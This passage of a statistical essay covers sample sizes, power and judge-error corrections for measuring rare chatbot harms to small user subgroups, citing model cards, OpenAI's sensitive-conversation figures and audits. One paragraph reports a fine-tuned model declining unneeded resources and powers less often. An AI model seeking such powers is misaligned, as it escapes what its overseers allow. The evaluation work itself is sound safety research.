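Kaur ranks an upper bound as the weakest claim because one is available at any sample size. She compares the requirements with eight existing test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. The largest can support every claim in the 1% column but only the first in the 0.1% column. A developer who samples at random must multiply every number in the table by 1,000 for a subgroup with a 0.1% share.

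Kaur also derives a rate below which no feasible benchmark can help. If N is the largest number of trials that anyone could afford, r is the ratio of the acceptable rate to the elevated one, and τ is the value of Λ that the analyst wants to reach, the boundary is approximately

p_min = −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and a modest goal of halving the odds, the boundary is 0.0014%, or about one in 72,000. For rarer harms, she argues, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The boundary is much higher for a small group. If the 100,000 trials are a random sample of all conversations, only about 100 come from the subgroup in the running example, which raises the boundary to about 1.4%, or about 4.5% for a tenfold change in the odds.

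Kaur describes p as the harm rate of the category, but in the formula it is the rate that the analyst wants to exclude, and the true rate can be much lower. A group with a true rate of 0.0001% would almost certainly pass a test of 2,995 conversations, and the developer could then certify that its rate is below 0.1%. But no feasible benchmark can distinguish a rate of 0.001% from one of 0.0005%. Whether that matters depends on the limit the developer has to meet.

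The sample sizes also depend heavily on the two hypotheses. Kaur needs 458 clean trials to cut the odds of a 1% rate tenfold if the alternative is 0.5%, 230 if it is near zero, and 2,281 if it is 0.9%. In the running example, the natural question is whether the subgroup's rate is 0.1%, like everyone else's, or 5%, and 46 clean conversations cut the odds of the 5% rate tenfold.

Comparing a fixed pair of rates can also mislead. One harmful output among 520 favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of nearly 7, since we would expect two or three harmful outputs at 0.5% and five at 1%. This is the correct way to choose between those two rates, but the result would not be reassuring if the limit were 0.1%.

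A developer could instead spread the prior probability over all possible rates, but the answer then depends on how it is spread. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when no event has occurred. After 299 clean conversations, a flat prior gives a 95% upper bound of 1.0%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.64%. The paper therefore recommends using real prior information. The prior can easily decide the outcome for a small subgroup, so a developer would need to justify that information to outsiders. I think the Clopper–Pearson bound is the safer default for a public claim, even though it cannot give the probability that the group is unsafe.

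### Correlated conversations

Every sample size so far assumes independent trials. Kaur acknowledges that real test sets often violate this, because developers generate many prompts from a few templates, and responses to similar prompts tend to be similar. Conversations with the same person can be correlated too. The standard correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of observations per cluster and ρ is the intraclass correlation. ρ is 0 if observations in the same cluster are no more alike than others, and 1 if they are always identical. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

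Suppose a developer has 300 clean conversations from the subgroup, ten from each of 30 people, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the effective sample size is about 158, and the upper bound rises from 1.0% to 1.9%. Kaur calls substituting the effective sample size a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each person has their own harm rate. Under that model the bound is 1.4%. If ρ were 1, the 300 conversations would count as only 30 trials, and the bound would be 9.5%.

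The developer can't tell from the clean sample which of these is right, because without any harmful conversations there is no variation from which to estimate ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for grouped questions, but with zero failures these are zero, just like ordinary standard errors. Bowyer and colleagues tested both kinds on small clustered samples, and neither gave intervals with the right coverage. The developer therefore has to take ρ from an earlier, larger dataset, or avoid the problem by taking one conversation from each of 300 people.

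A simple random sample of individual conversations mostly avoids clustering, even if a few people suffer most of the harm, because it doesn't select each person's conversations as a group. Clustering is a bigger concern for test prompts and for complete chat histories like those Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected.

Some recent papers have measured the effect in tests of language models:

| Source | Observations per cluster | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
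|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Granularity Gap* | about 25 | 0.171 | 5.15 | 1,716 of 8,830 |
| *Who Gets Named* | 20 | 0.258 | 5.90 | 407 of 2,400 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | about 45 | 0.896 | about 40 | 127 to 133 |

*The Granularity Gap* (2026) tests Google's Gemini models for sycophancy with the same 350 prompts under many conditions. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studies when models name individual people, and *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, derives many questions from each rule. None of these papers measures harm to users, and ρ may be quite different for rare harms. But if a safety test had a design effect of 5, a developer would need about 1,500 clean responses instead of 299 to certify a rate below 1%.

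Repeating the same prompts does little to make up the difference. The effective sample size from a single prompt cannot exceed 1/ρ, however often the model answers it. With the ρ in *Who Gets Named*, the limit is about four independent trials per prompt. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds an even smaller gain when a model rates the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

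Correlation also matters when harm builds up over several conversations. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that must complete several steps of a dangerous task, and shows how a hidden common cause can invalidate a calculation based on separate tests of each step. The same can happen with a chatbot. Suppose 1% of users have a trait that makes the chatbot reinforce their delusions in every conversation, and it never does so with anyone else. A test on single conversations would find a rate of 1%. If conversations were independent, one user in 10,000 would experience this twice in a row, but the true figure is one in 100.

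Published zero counts often leave the number of independent trials unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected zero or near-zero results from AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks with 30 attempts each. In Google's report on Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts should go straight into the zero-failure formula. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) is more careful in its own test of an AI evaluation method. It found no false signals in 20 components and based its safety claim on the resulting upper bound of 13.9% on the false-signal rate. Splitting the same components by test regime gave 54 clean cases and a bound of 5.4%, which the paper treats as only descriptive.

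The Claude 2 model card reports four flagged prompts out of 328, an example of how much can depend on this choice. Counting prompts, Kaur calculates a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The one-sided upper bound is 2.8%, so the result could support a limit of 3% but not 1%. Supporting a 1% limit with four failures would take 913 prompts.

It would be wrong to divide the same four failures by all 1,640 responses (five per prompt), and also wrong to treat those responses as independent. Doing both would give an upper bound of 0.56%, low enough to certify the 1% limit. But the four flagged prompts could have produced as many as 20 harmful responses, and the responses were clearly correlated, since according to the card one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples. If a single harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response can't be higher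 than the rate per prompt, so 2.8% is a valid upper bound for both. Calculating a tighter bound would require Anthropic to publish the number of harmful responses to each prompt.

That bound holds only for prompts like the ones in the test. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* describes these as harmful requests, including common jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). The bound therefore doesn't apply to ordinary conversations with any subgroup of users.

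## Detecting a difference between subgroups or model versions

A bound on a subgroup's harm rate involves one uncertain rate, but a comparison involves two, so it often needs more data. Suppose a developer releases an update that halves the harm rate of the subgroup in the running example, from 5% to 2.5%. To detect this, the developer labels n of the group's conversations with the old version and n with the new one, and tests whether the rates differ. The usual formula for n is

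n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true harm rates with the old and new versions. If a conversation scores 1 when it is harmful and 0 when it is not, p(1 − p) is the variance of that score, so the term in square brackets is the sum of the variances for the two versions. The value of z₁ determines how often the test reports a difference when none exists, and is 1.96 for the usual 5% in a two-sided test. The value of z₂ determines the power, and is 0.84 for 80%.

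Here (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85 and the rest of the formula is 0.071875 / 0.000625 = 115, so n is 903. A developer who samples at random therefore needs about 900,000 conversations per version, or 1.8 million in all. If the 1.5 million conversations that Sharma and colleagues classified were split evenly between two versions, the power would be about 72%.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small changes are very expensive to detect:

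| Change in the subgroup's harm rate | Subgroup conversations per version | Random conversations per version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 1% | 282 | 282,000 |
| 5% to 10% | 432 | 432,000 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 903 | 903,000 |
| 5% to 4% | 6,743 | 6,743,000 |

The first row is rough, because the formula uses a normal approximation and the second sample would contain only about three harmful conversations.

Often the sample size is fixed, and the developer can then calculate the *minimum detectable effect*, which is the smallest true difference that the study would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. With 300 subgroup conversations per version and a rate of 5% in the old version, the developer could detect a fall to about 1.1% or a rise to about 11.2% with 80% power. The power to detect a fall to 2.5% would be only 37%.

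At 80% power, the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimated difference. Halving this minimum takes four times as many questions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the 2.8 rule to state the smallest change in behaviour his tests can detect after fine-tuning. For his set of 35 harmful requests, that is a shift of 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the comparison.

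### A small group against a large one

When the two samples differ in size, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

A random sample of a million conversations contains about 1,000 from the subgroup in the running example and 999,000 from everyone else. The subgroup contributes 0.0000475 to the sum under the square root, and everyone else contributes 0.000000001. The standard error of the difference is 0.69 percentage points, and it would be almost the same if the developer knew everyone else's harm rate exactly.

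The small group's sample size would limit the precision of the comparison even if everyone else's harm rate were higher. If both groups had a harm rate of 5%, 1,000 conversations from each would give a standard error of 0.97 percentage points for the difference. Increasing the large group's sample to 10,000 would reduce it to 0.72, but no amount of further data from that group could bring it below 0.69.

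In the running example, the gap between the subgroup's harm rate and everyone else's is wide enough that even a small sample can reveal it. Among 32 subgroup conversations, there is an 81% chance that at least one is harmful. If the group's rate were 0.1%, like everyone else's, that chance would be only about 3%. Detecting this gap is much easier than detecting that an update has halved the subgroup's harm rate.

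### Whether an update helped one group less

A developer may also want to know whether an update helped the subgroup less than it helped everyone else. Statisticians call this difference of differences an interaction, and it is harder to estimate than either change alone. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives how much larger the sample must be for two groups of equal size.

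Suppose a developer scores N conversations, half with each version, and the standard deviation of a single score is σ everywhere. The variance of each version's average is σ²/(N/2), so the estimated overall change has variance 4σ²/N. To compare the changes in two groups, the developer splits the data into four cells of N/4 conversations, and each cell's average has variance 4σ²/N. The difference between the two groups' changes, called the interaction, combines all four averages, so its variance is 16σ²/N. This is four times the variance of the overall change, so detecting an interaction takes four times as much data as detecting an overall change of the same size.

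Interactions are often smaller than overall effects. If the interaction is half as large as the overall effect, detecting it with the same power takes 16 times the sample size, and a study with 80% power for the overall effect has 10% power for the interaction. Gelman adds that statistically significant results from such a study would exaggerate the interaction more than threefold on average.

For a subgroup with share s, the same derivation gives a factor of 1/(s(1 − s)) instead of four. This is about 11 for a subgroup with a tenth of all conversations and about 1,000 for one with 0.1%. For a very small group, nearly all of this factor comes from measuring the group's own change.

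The answer can also depend on the scale used to measure the change. Suppose an update lowers everyone else's harm rate from 0.1% to 0.05% and the subgroup's from 5% to 4%. The subgroup's rate fell twenty times as much in percentage points, but it fell by only a fifth while everyone else's halved. Detecting that the proportional reduction was smaller would take about 1,600 subgroup conversations per version, assuming random sampling. The developer should choose the scale before seeing the results. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification benchmark, used log-odds to compare the effects of prompts on two test sets because accuracy was about twenty points higher on one set, which left less room for improvement there.

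If a developer tests an update separately in each group and only one result is significant, it doesn't follow that the update worked in one group and failed in the other. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, calls that common inference bad reasoning. Suppose an update halves the harm rate both in a subgroup and among everyone else, and the developer samples 200,000 conversations per version, of which only 200 come from the subgroup. The improvement for everyone else will almost certainly be significant, but the subgroup's will be nonsignificant about three times in four.

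Medical researchers have studied this mistake in simulated trials. *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004) found a significant effect in only one of the subgroups in 7% to 64% of simulations, depending on the trial's characteristics. A trial with 80% power for the overall effect had 29% power for an interaction of the same size, which agrees with Gelman's derivation.

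### Showing that a group is no worse off

A nonsignificant result can come from a small difference or a small sample. Suppose a developer labels 300 of a subgroup's conversations from before a model update and 300 from after it, and finds 15 harmful ones in each set. The estimated difference is zero, but its 95% interval runs from −3.5 to +3.5 points, so the update could have raised the group's rate considerably. If the true rate had risen from 5% to 7.5%, a study of this size would have missed the change about three times in four.

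In one of Kaplan's comparisons, a model refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on correct medical advice and 79% afterwards. With 35 questions, he could not distinguish this drop from noise.

A nonsignificant result is more informative when the study had high power. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* accepts such a result as evidence against a large difference between groups if the test had very high power to detect the smallest difference that matters. The researcher must choose that difference in advance rather than use the observed one, because power calculated from the observed difference mostly repeats the result of the significance test.

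To show that the new version is no worse, the developer needs a non-inferiority test, in which the upper bound on the increase must fall below a chosen margin M. The sample size per version is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (M − d)²,

where d is the true increase and 1.645 corresponds to one-sided 95% confidence. If both versions have a true rate of 5% and the margin is one percentage point, 80% power takes about 5,900 subgroup conversations per version. If the new version is actually one point better, about 1,300 are enough. If it is half a point worse, which is still within the margin, about 24,600 are necessary.

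The margin therefore has a large effect on the sample size required, and it is also a decision about how much harm to accept. A one-point margin allows a 5% rate to rise by a fifth, to 6%, but allows a 0.1% rate to rise to 1.1%, eleven times as high. Small increases can also add up over repeated updates. If each of ten updates adds half a point and the developer compares each version only with the previous one, all ten could pass while the subgroup's rate doubles from 5% to 10%. Comparing every version with the original would limit this drift.

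The test needs fewer conversations when the developer wants to show that a safe subgroup fares no worse than everyone else. If everyone else's rate is 0.1% and the margin is one percentage point, the developer must show that the subgroup's rate is below 1.1%. A large sample gives a precise estimate of everyone else's rate, so this is almost the same as certifying a single group, and 271 conversations without a failure are enough.

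Kaplan reports something similar for changes in either direction. His equivalence bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval for the change. One of his experiments shows that such a result may not hold when a model's settings change. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice that was 75% harmful, and tested whether it would decline resources and powers that its task did not require. With reasoning switched on, it declined them 1.2 percentage points less often than a model trained only on correct advice, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points less to 1.4 points more. That interval would fall within a five-point margin. With reasoning switched off, the same model declined them 30 points less often.

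### Testing both versions on the same prompts

Developers can save data by giving both versions the same prompts. Some prompts are more likely than others to produce a harmful response from any version, and pairing removes much of the noise that comes from which prompts happen to be in each sample. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the prompts on which the versions differ. If the versions are equally harmful, those prompts should favour each version about equally often. The sample size becomes

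n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²,

where b is the share of prompts on which only the old version gives a harmful response, and c is the share on which only the new version does.

If the update in the running example only removes failures, b is 2.5% and c is zero, so the developer needs about 307 prompts. If it fixes 3.5% of prompts but breaks 1%, the developer needs 558. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, the developer needs 903, as before. Even then, pairing halves the number of subgroup prompts the developer has to find, because each prompt is used to test both versions.

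Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 in 40 comparisons between open models on public benchmarks, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. Those benchmarks measured accuracy, and the reduction could be different for rare harms. Kotawala also warns that several popular power calculators give the size of one of two independent samples, and that applying the usual correction for pairing to that number gives about half the correct sample size. In one example, the result is 515 questions instead of 1,028.

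Repeated answers can also help here, although they add little when the developer wants to bound a single harm rate. Pairing cancels much of the variation between prompts, so more of the remaining noise comes from the randomness of the models' answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this randomness is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. In Miller's invented example with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question from each model instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

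Pairing is harder with whole conversations. A developer can replay a user's first message to a new version, but the user wrote the later messages in response to the old version. A paired test on single replies could therefore miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Pairing can also isolate the effect of a user's situation. Jiang and colleagues did this with customer messages that differed by one sentence. That design does not measure the full gap between real groups, whose members also ask different questions.

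### What subgroup audits can detect

Dividing patients into subgroups can leave too few in each to audit a medical model reliably. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an auditing method on simulated patients for 16 diseases, dividing the patients by 15 traits, such as age and insurance, and by three combinations of traits. The resulting 78 subgroups had a median of 308 patients, and the smallest had 30. By the paper's estimate, detecting a five-point gap in error rates with 80% power requires roughly 8,000 patients per group, far more than any subgroup had.

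The paper's power table does not quite support that figure. It gives 73% power at 8,000 patients, which implies that 80% would take about 9,500. A bigger problem is that, at 1,000 patients, the table lists a minimum detectable gap of 4.6 points but only 15% power to detect a gap of five points. These cannot both be right if the minimum refers to 80% power. The two columns would roughly agree if one counted all patients and the other only those with the disease, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

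A separate formula in the paper is more reliable, and its results match the detailed table for each trait. It counts only patients who have the disease, because a model's rate of missed cases can be measured only in them. Under its assumptions, detecting a five-point gap takes about 1,320 such patients per cell. Even for sex, the trait with the most data, the smaller cell had only 149. The main conclusion therefore holds despite the errors in the power table.

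For age, the largest gap between groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease. The minimum detectable gap was 33 points, so Roy and colleagues rightly say that this result is not evidence that the model treats age groups equally. However, the formula for the minimum gap only roughly predicts which gaps their tests find significant. The gap for disability was 9.5 points, well below its minimum of 17, but it was significant for all 16 diseases. This may be because the tests pooled three simulated cohorts and covered false alarms, which the formula ignores.

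The same restriction to relevant cases can apply to chatbots. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot misses signs of a crisis more often in Burmese than in English. The developer can use only conversations in which the user is in crisis. If these are 1% of Burmese conversations, finding 1,320 of them would take about 132,000 conversations.

Real patient data show a similar shortage. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care. Of the 156 subgroups with a calculable required size, 57 were large enough. The share was 75% for groups defined by one trait, 31% for two and 0% for three. The most worrying estimate was for patients aged 80 or over with a cardiac diagnosis, but that group was too small for a firm conclusion.

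Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for different group sizes. In a paired test with five prompts, even if the old version failed every time and the new one never did, the two-sided p-value would be 6.25%, above the usual 5% threshold. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling a group unresolved when the test finds no difference and the sample is too small. If there is reason to suspect harm in such a group, it advises auditors to examine how the system makes decisions and what information it uses.

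## Errors in identifying group members and labelling harm

The sample sizes above assume that the developer knows which conversations come from the subgroup and which responses are harmful. But someone has to label both, usually with the help of a language model, and either label can be wrong. Sometimes nobody is looking for the group. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

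### Finding the subgroup's conversations

Suppose a classifier for the subgroup in the running example has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the group's conversations, and a *specificity* of 99.9%, meaning it leaves 99.9% of all other conversations unflagged. A million conversations include 1,000 from the subgroup. The classifier flags 900 of these, along with 0.1% of the other 999,000, which is 999. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged conversations that come from the group, is 900 out of 1,899, or 47%.

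Of the 900 correctly flagged conversations, 45 (5%) are harmful. The 999 wrongly flagged ones add about one more. A developer who labels harm perfectly will therefore find about 46 harmful conversations among the 1,899 flagged and estimate the group's harm rate at about 2.4%, about half the true rate.

Specificity has a large effect because, for every conversation the classifier should find, there are 999 others it could flag by mistake. Sensitivity is 90% throughout the table.

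| Specificity | Positive predictive value | Harm rate among flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 90% | 4.5% |
| 99.9% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2% | 0.2% |

Better sensitivity would hardly raise the positive predictive value. At a specificity of 99.9%, that value would be only 50% even if the classifier found all of the group's conversations.

A developer who knows the positive predictive value (PPV) can undo the dilution. If h is the group's harm rate and h₀ is everyone else's, then

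harm rate among flagged conversations = PPV × h + (1 − PPV) × h₀.

Substituting 2.42%, 47.4% and 0.1% recovers h = 5%. The developer can estimate the PPV by having people check a random sample of the flagged conversations.

The dilution also raises the required sample sizes. Certifying that the group's rate is below 1% takes 631 flagged conversations with no harm instead of 299, because the developer has to allow for the possibility that all the harm falls on the 47% who are real members. If an update halves the group's harm rate, the rate among flagged conversations falls from 2.4% to 1.2%, and detecting that drop with 80% power takes about 2,000 flagged conversations per version instead of 903. Judging these samples is still far less work than judging 299,000 random conversations.

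### When the classifier's mistakes depend on harm

These calculations assume that, within the group, the classifier is as likely to flag a harmful conversation as a harmless one, and that the same is true outside the group.

That assumption can easily fail. A person in crisis may write indirectly, which can lead a chatbot to respond badly and a classifier to miss the conversation. Suppose the classifier misses half of the subgroup's harmful conversations but few of its harmless ones, so that its overall sensitivity is still 90%. The 900 flagged members then include only 25 harmful conversations. The harm rate among all flagged conversations falls to 1.4%, and the correction gives 2.8% instead of 5%.

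Mistakes about the harm rate outside the group can push the estimate the other way. The wrongly flagged conversations are probably not typical, since many will involve people who are upset but not in crisis. If their harm rate is 2% and the developer assumes 0.1%, the corrected estimate is 7.1%.

The classifier misses a tenth of the group's conversations. If a developer assumes nothing about these, all of them could be harmful, so finding no harm in the flagged conversations can't rule out a harm rate of 10% for the group. Certifying a lower limit requires labelling some unflagged conversations, and only about one in 10,000 of those comes from the group. Weighted sampling can reduce the number that need labels.

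There is some evidence that classifiers miss serious cases. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT has let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated the content's severity. A developer who used such a classifier to find people in crisis would tend to miss the conversations in which the safeguards had also failed.

For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers using ChatGPT's teen mode explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. The parents' accounts received no alerts, and the cause is in dispute. If these were 12 independent trials of a working system, the upper bound on the chance of an alert would be 22%.

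OpenAI disputes that the system was working at the time. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, OpenAI said that linking the accounts and activating alerts can take several hours, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the assessment, replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations. If alerts depend on a long history, the system will tend to miss people whose crisis has just begun.

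### Correcting the harm rate for a judge's errors

Now suppose the developer has the right conversations but uses a language model to judge whether each one is harmful. Let h be the true harm rate, r the judge's sensitivity, and f its false positive rate, which is one minus its specificity. The judge flags a share r of the harmful conversations and a share f of the harmless ones, so the total share it flags is

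q = r × h + f × (1 − h).

Collecting the terms that contain h gives q − f = (r − f) × h, and therefore

h = (q − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for screening tests. It works only if the judge is more likely to flag a harmful conversation than a harmless one.

With r = 90% and f = 1%, the judge would flag 5.45% of the subgroup's conversations in the running example and 1.09% of everyone else's. The subgroup's flagged rate is only five times as high as everyone else's, although its true rate is fifty times as high. The correction recovers the true rates of 5% and 0.1%.

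When harm is rare, false positives distort the estimated rate far more than missed cases do, because there are far more harmless conversations to flag wrongly than harmful ones to miss. If the true rate is 0.1%, a judge that misses a tenth of the harmful conversations and makes no other errors would give an estimate of 0.09%. A judge that misses none but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations would give an estimate of about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

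Pinterest faces this problem when it estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. The company samples content every day and has a language model label it. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that at a true prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of detections false. The estimate is then almost twice the true value, and still 90% too high if the model also misses a tenth of the violations.

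Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure internally. It switches to the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the difference between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. When the figure rises suddenly, staff relabel the same sample and send the most influential detections to experts before accepting that anything has changed.

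Checking whether a judge's false positive rate is low enough can require a large validation set. If the measured harm rate is 0.1%, showing that the false positive rate is below a tenth of that, or 0.01%, takes almost 30,000 harmless items without a single false alarm, by the zero-failure formula. When harm is rare, a small validation set with no false positives is therefore weak evidence that the false positive rate is low enough.

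False positives also make zero-failure certification impractical. If the false positive rate f is 1%, even a group with no harmful conversations has only a 5% chance of producing no flags in 299 conversations. The developer can have people check every flagged conversation and remove the false alarms, but this doesn't find harmful conversations that were never flagged. With a sensitivity of 90%, certifying a 1% limit then takes 332 conversations instead of 299.

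The error rates used to correct the judge's results must also be accurate for the subgroup. Suppose Burmese speakers and everyone else both have a true harm rate of 0.1%, but the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations in Burmese and 1% in other languages. The measured harm rates will be about 3.1% and 1.1%, and they will differ entirely because of the judge's errors. Correcting both with error rates averaged over all users would not remove the difference. A random sample of 1,000 human-labelled conversations contains about one from a subgroup with a 0.1% share, so the developer needs a separate human-labelled sample of the subgroup's conversations.

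### Prediction-powered inference

Another correction, *prediction-powered inference*, does not require estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The developer has people label a random sample of conversations that the judge has also labelled, measures how far the judge's rate is from the human rate in that sample, and subtracts the difference from the judge's rate in the full dataset:

corrected rate = judge's rate in the full dataset − (judge's rate − human rate in the human-labelled sample).

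Suppose the judge flags 5.45% of a large set of the subgroup's conversations. In a random sample of 1,000 of these, it flags 55 and people label 50 as harmful. The judge's rate is 0.5 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected rate is 4.95%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the human-labelled sample is random. The paper also examines PPI++, a tuned version of prediction-powered inference that multiplies the judge's labels by a weight chosen to minimize the variance. If the judge is unreliable, the weight is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

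Their variance formulas give the number of human labels each method needs for the same precision. The table scales these numbers so that human labels alone require 100, and it assumes unlimited labels from a judge with r = 90% and f = 1%.

| Method | Harm rate of 5% (subgroup) | Harm rate of 0.1% (everyone else) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 100 | 100 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 37 | 1,261 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 30 | 1,000 |
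| PPI++ | 27 | 93 |

For the subgroup, the judge reduces human labelling by about two thirds. But at a harm rate of 0.1%, most of the judge's flags are false alarms, and both standard corrections need at least ten times as many human labels as using no judge. PPI++ avoids this increase by giving the judge's labels a weight of only 0.08, but it reduces human labelling by just 7%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the conditions under which the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than human labels alone. For the judge in the table, the correction is more precise only if the harm rate is above about 1.4%. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people choose the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark,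 AlpacaEval.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen because it can still work when the human-labelled set has a different harm rate from the main dataset. Developers often have such a set, since they collect difficult examples to test the judge. Suppose half of the human-labelled conversations are harmful. The judge would flag 45.5% of them, which is 4.5 points too low. Prediction-powered inference would then add 4.5 points to the 5.45% flagged in the subgroup and give a harm rate of almost 10%, twice the true figure. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 5%.

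This advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates in both sets, which is doubtful if one consists of obvious test cases. A judge might flag 99% of the harmful responses in a test set but only 60% of those in real conversations. With f still at 1%, the Rogan–Gladen correction would then estimate the subgroup's harm rate at 3%. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same sampling design for their validation sample as for the main sample. A developer who can do this for the subgroup has little reason to prefer Rogan–Gladen over PPI++.

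Whichever correction the developer uses, the confidence interval must account for the uncertainty from the human-labelled sample. Lee and colleagues give such an interval for the Rogan–Gladen correction. In simulations with 1,000 judged responses and 200 human labels, their interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time. An interval based on the judge's labels alone almost never did, except where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

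### A judge that flagged nothing

The Rogan–Gladen correction is useful only if the automated check flags some cases. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mistakes about what was in the customer's cart.

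When the judge flags nothing (q = 0), the correction gives h = −f / (r − f), which is zero or negative for any judge better than chance. If the gate can never flag a defect, r and f are both zero and the formula is undefined (0/0). A developer who treated the 100 passes as clean trials would have calculated an upper bound of 3% on the defect rate. Prediction-powered inference would still give an estimate, but when the judge never flags anything, that estimate is just the defect rate in the human-labelled sample.

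In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the gate did write notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. But its scoring categories covered only intent, brand voice and personalization, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. In any case, the scores did not affect the gate, which failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, did not respond or violated a fixed rule. A developer who sees a harm rate of zero should therefore check that the system can report a rate above zero.

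The study used test conversations chosen to be difficult, and the defects were mostly faulty orders, so it provides little evidence about how often judges miss harm to vulnerable users. Human labels also had errors. Two people independently labelled 80 conversations, and one found 15 with defects while the other found nine. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of these one of them had missed a real defect. Both corrections treat human labels as correct, so they would carry such omissions into the final estimate.

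### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

These errors affect OpenAI's announcement of October 27, 2025, on sensitive conversations. OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of three kinds of problem, and how much an update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
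| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Reduction in real use, compared with the August version of GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Reduction according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Size of the clinicians' sample | 677 | 630 | 507 |
| Compliance in automated tests, August version and update | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

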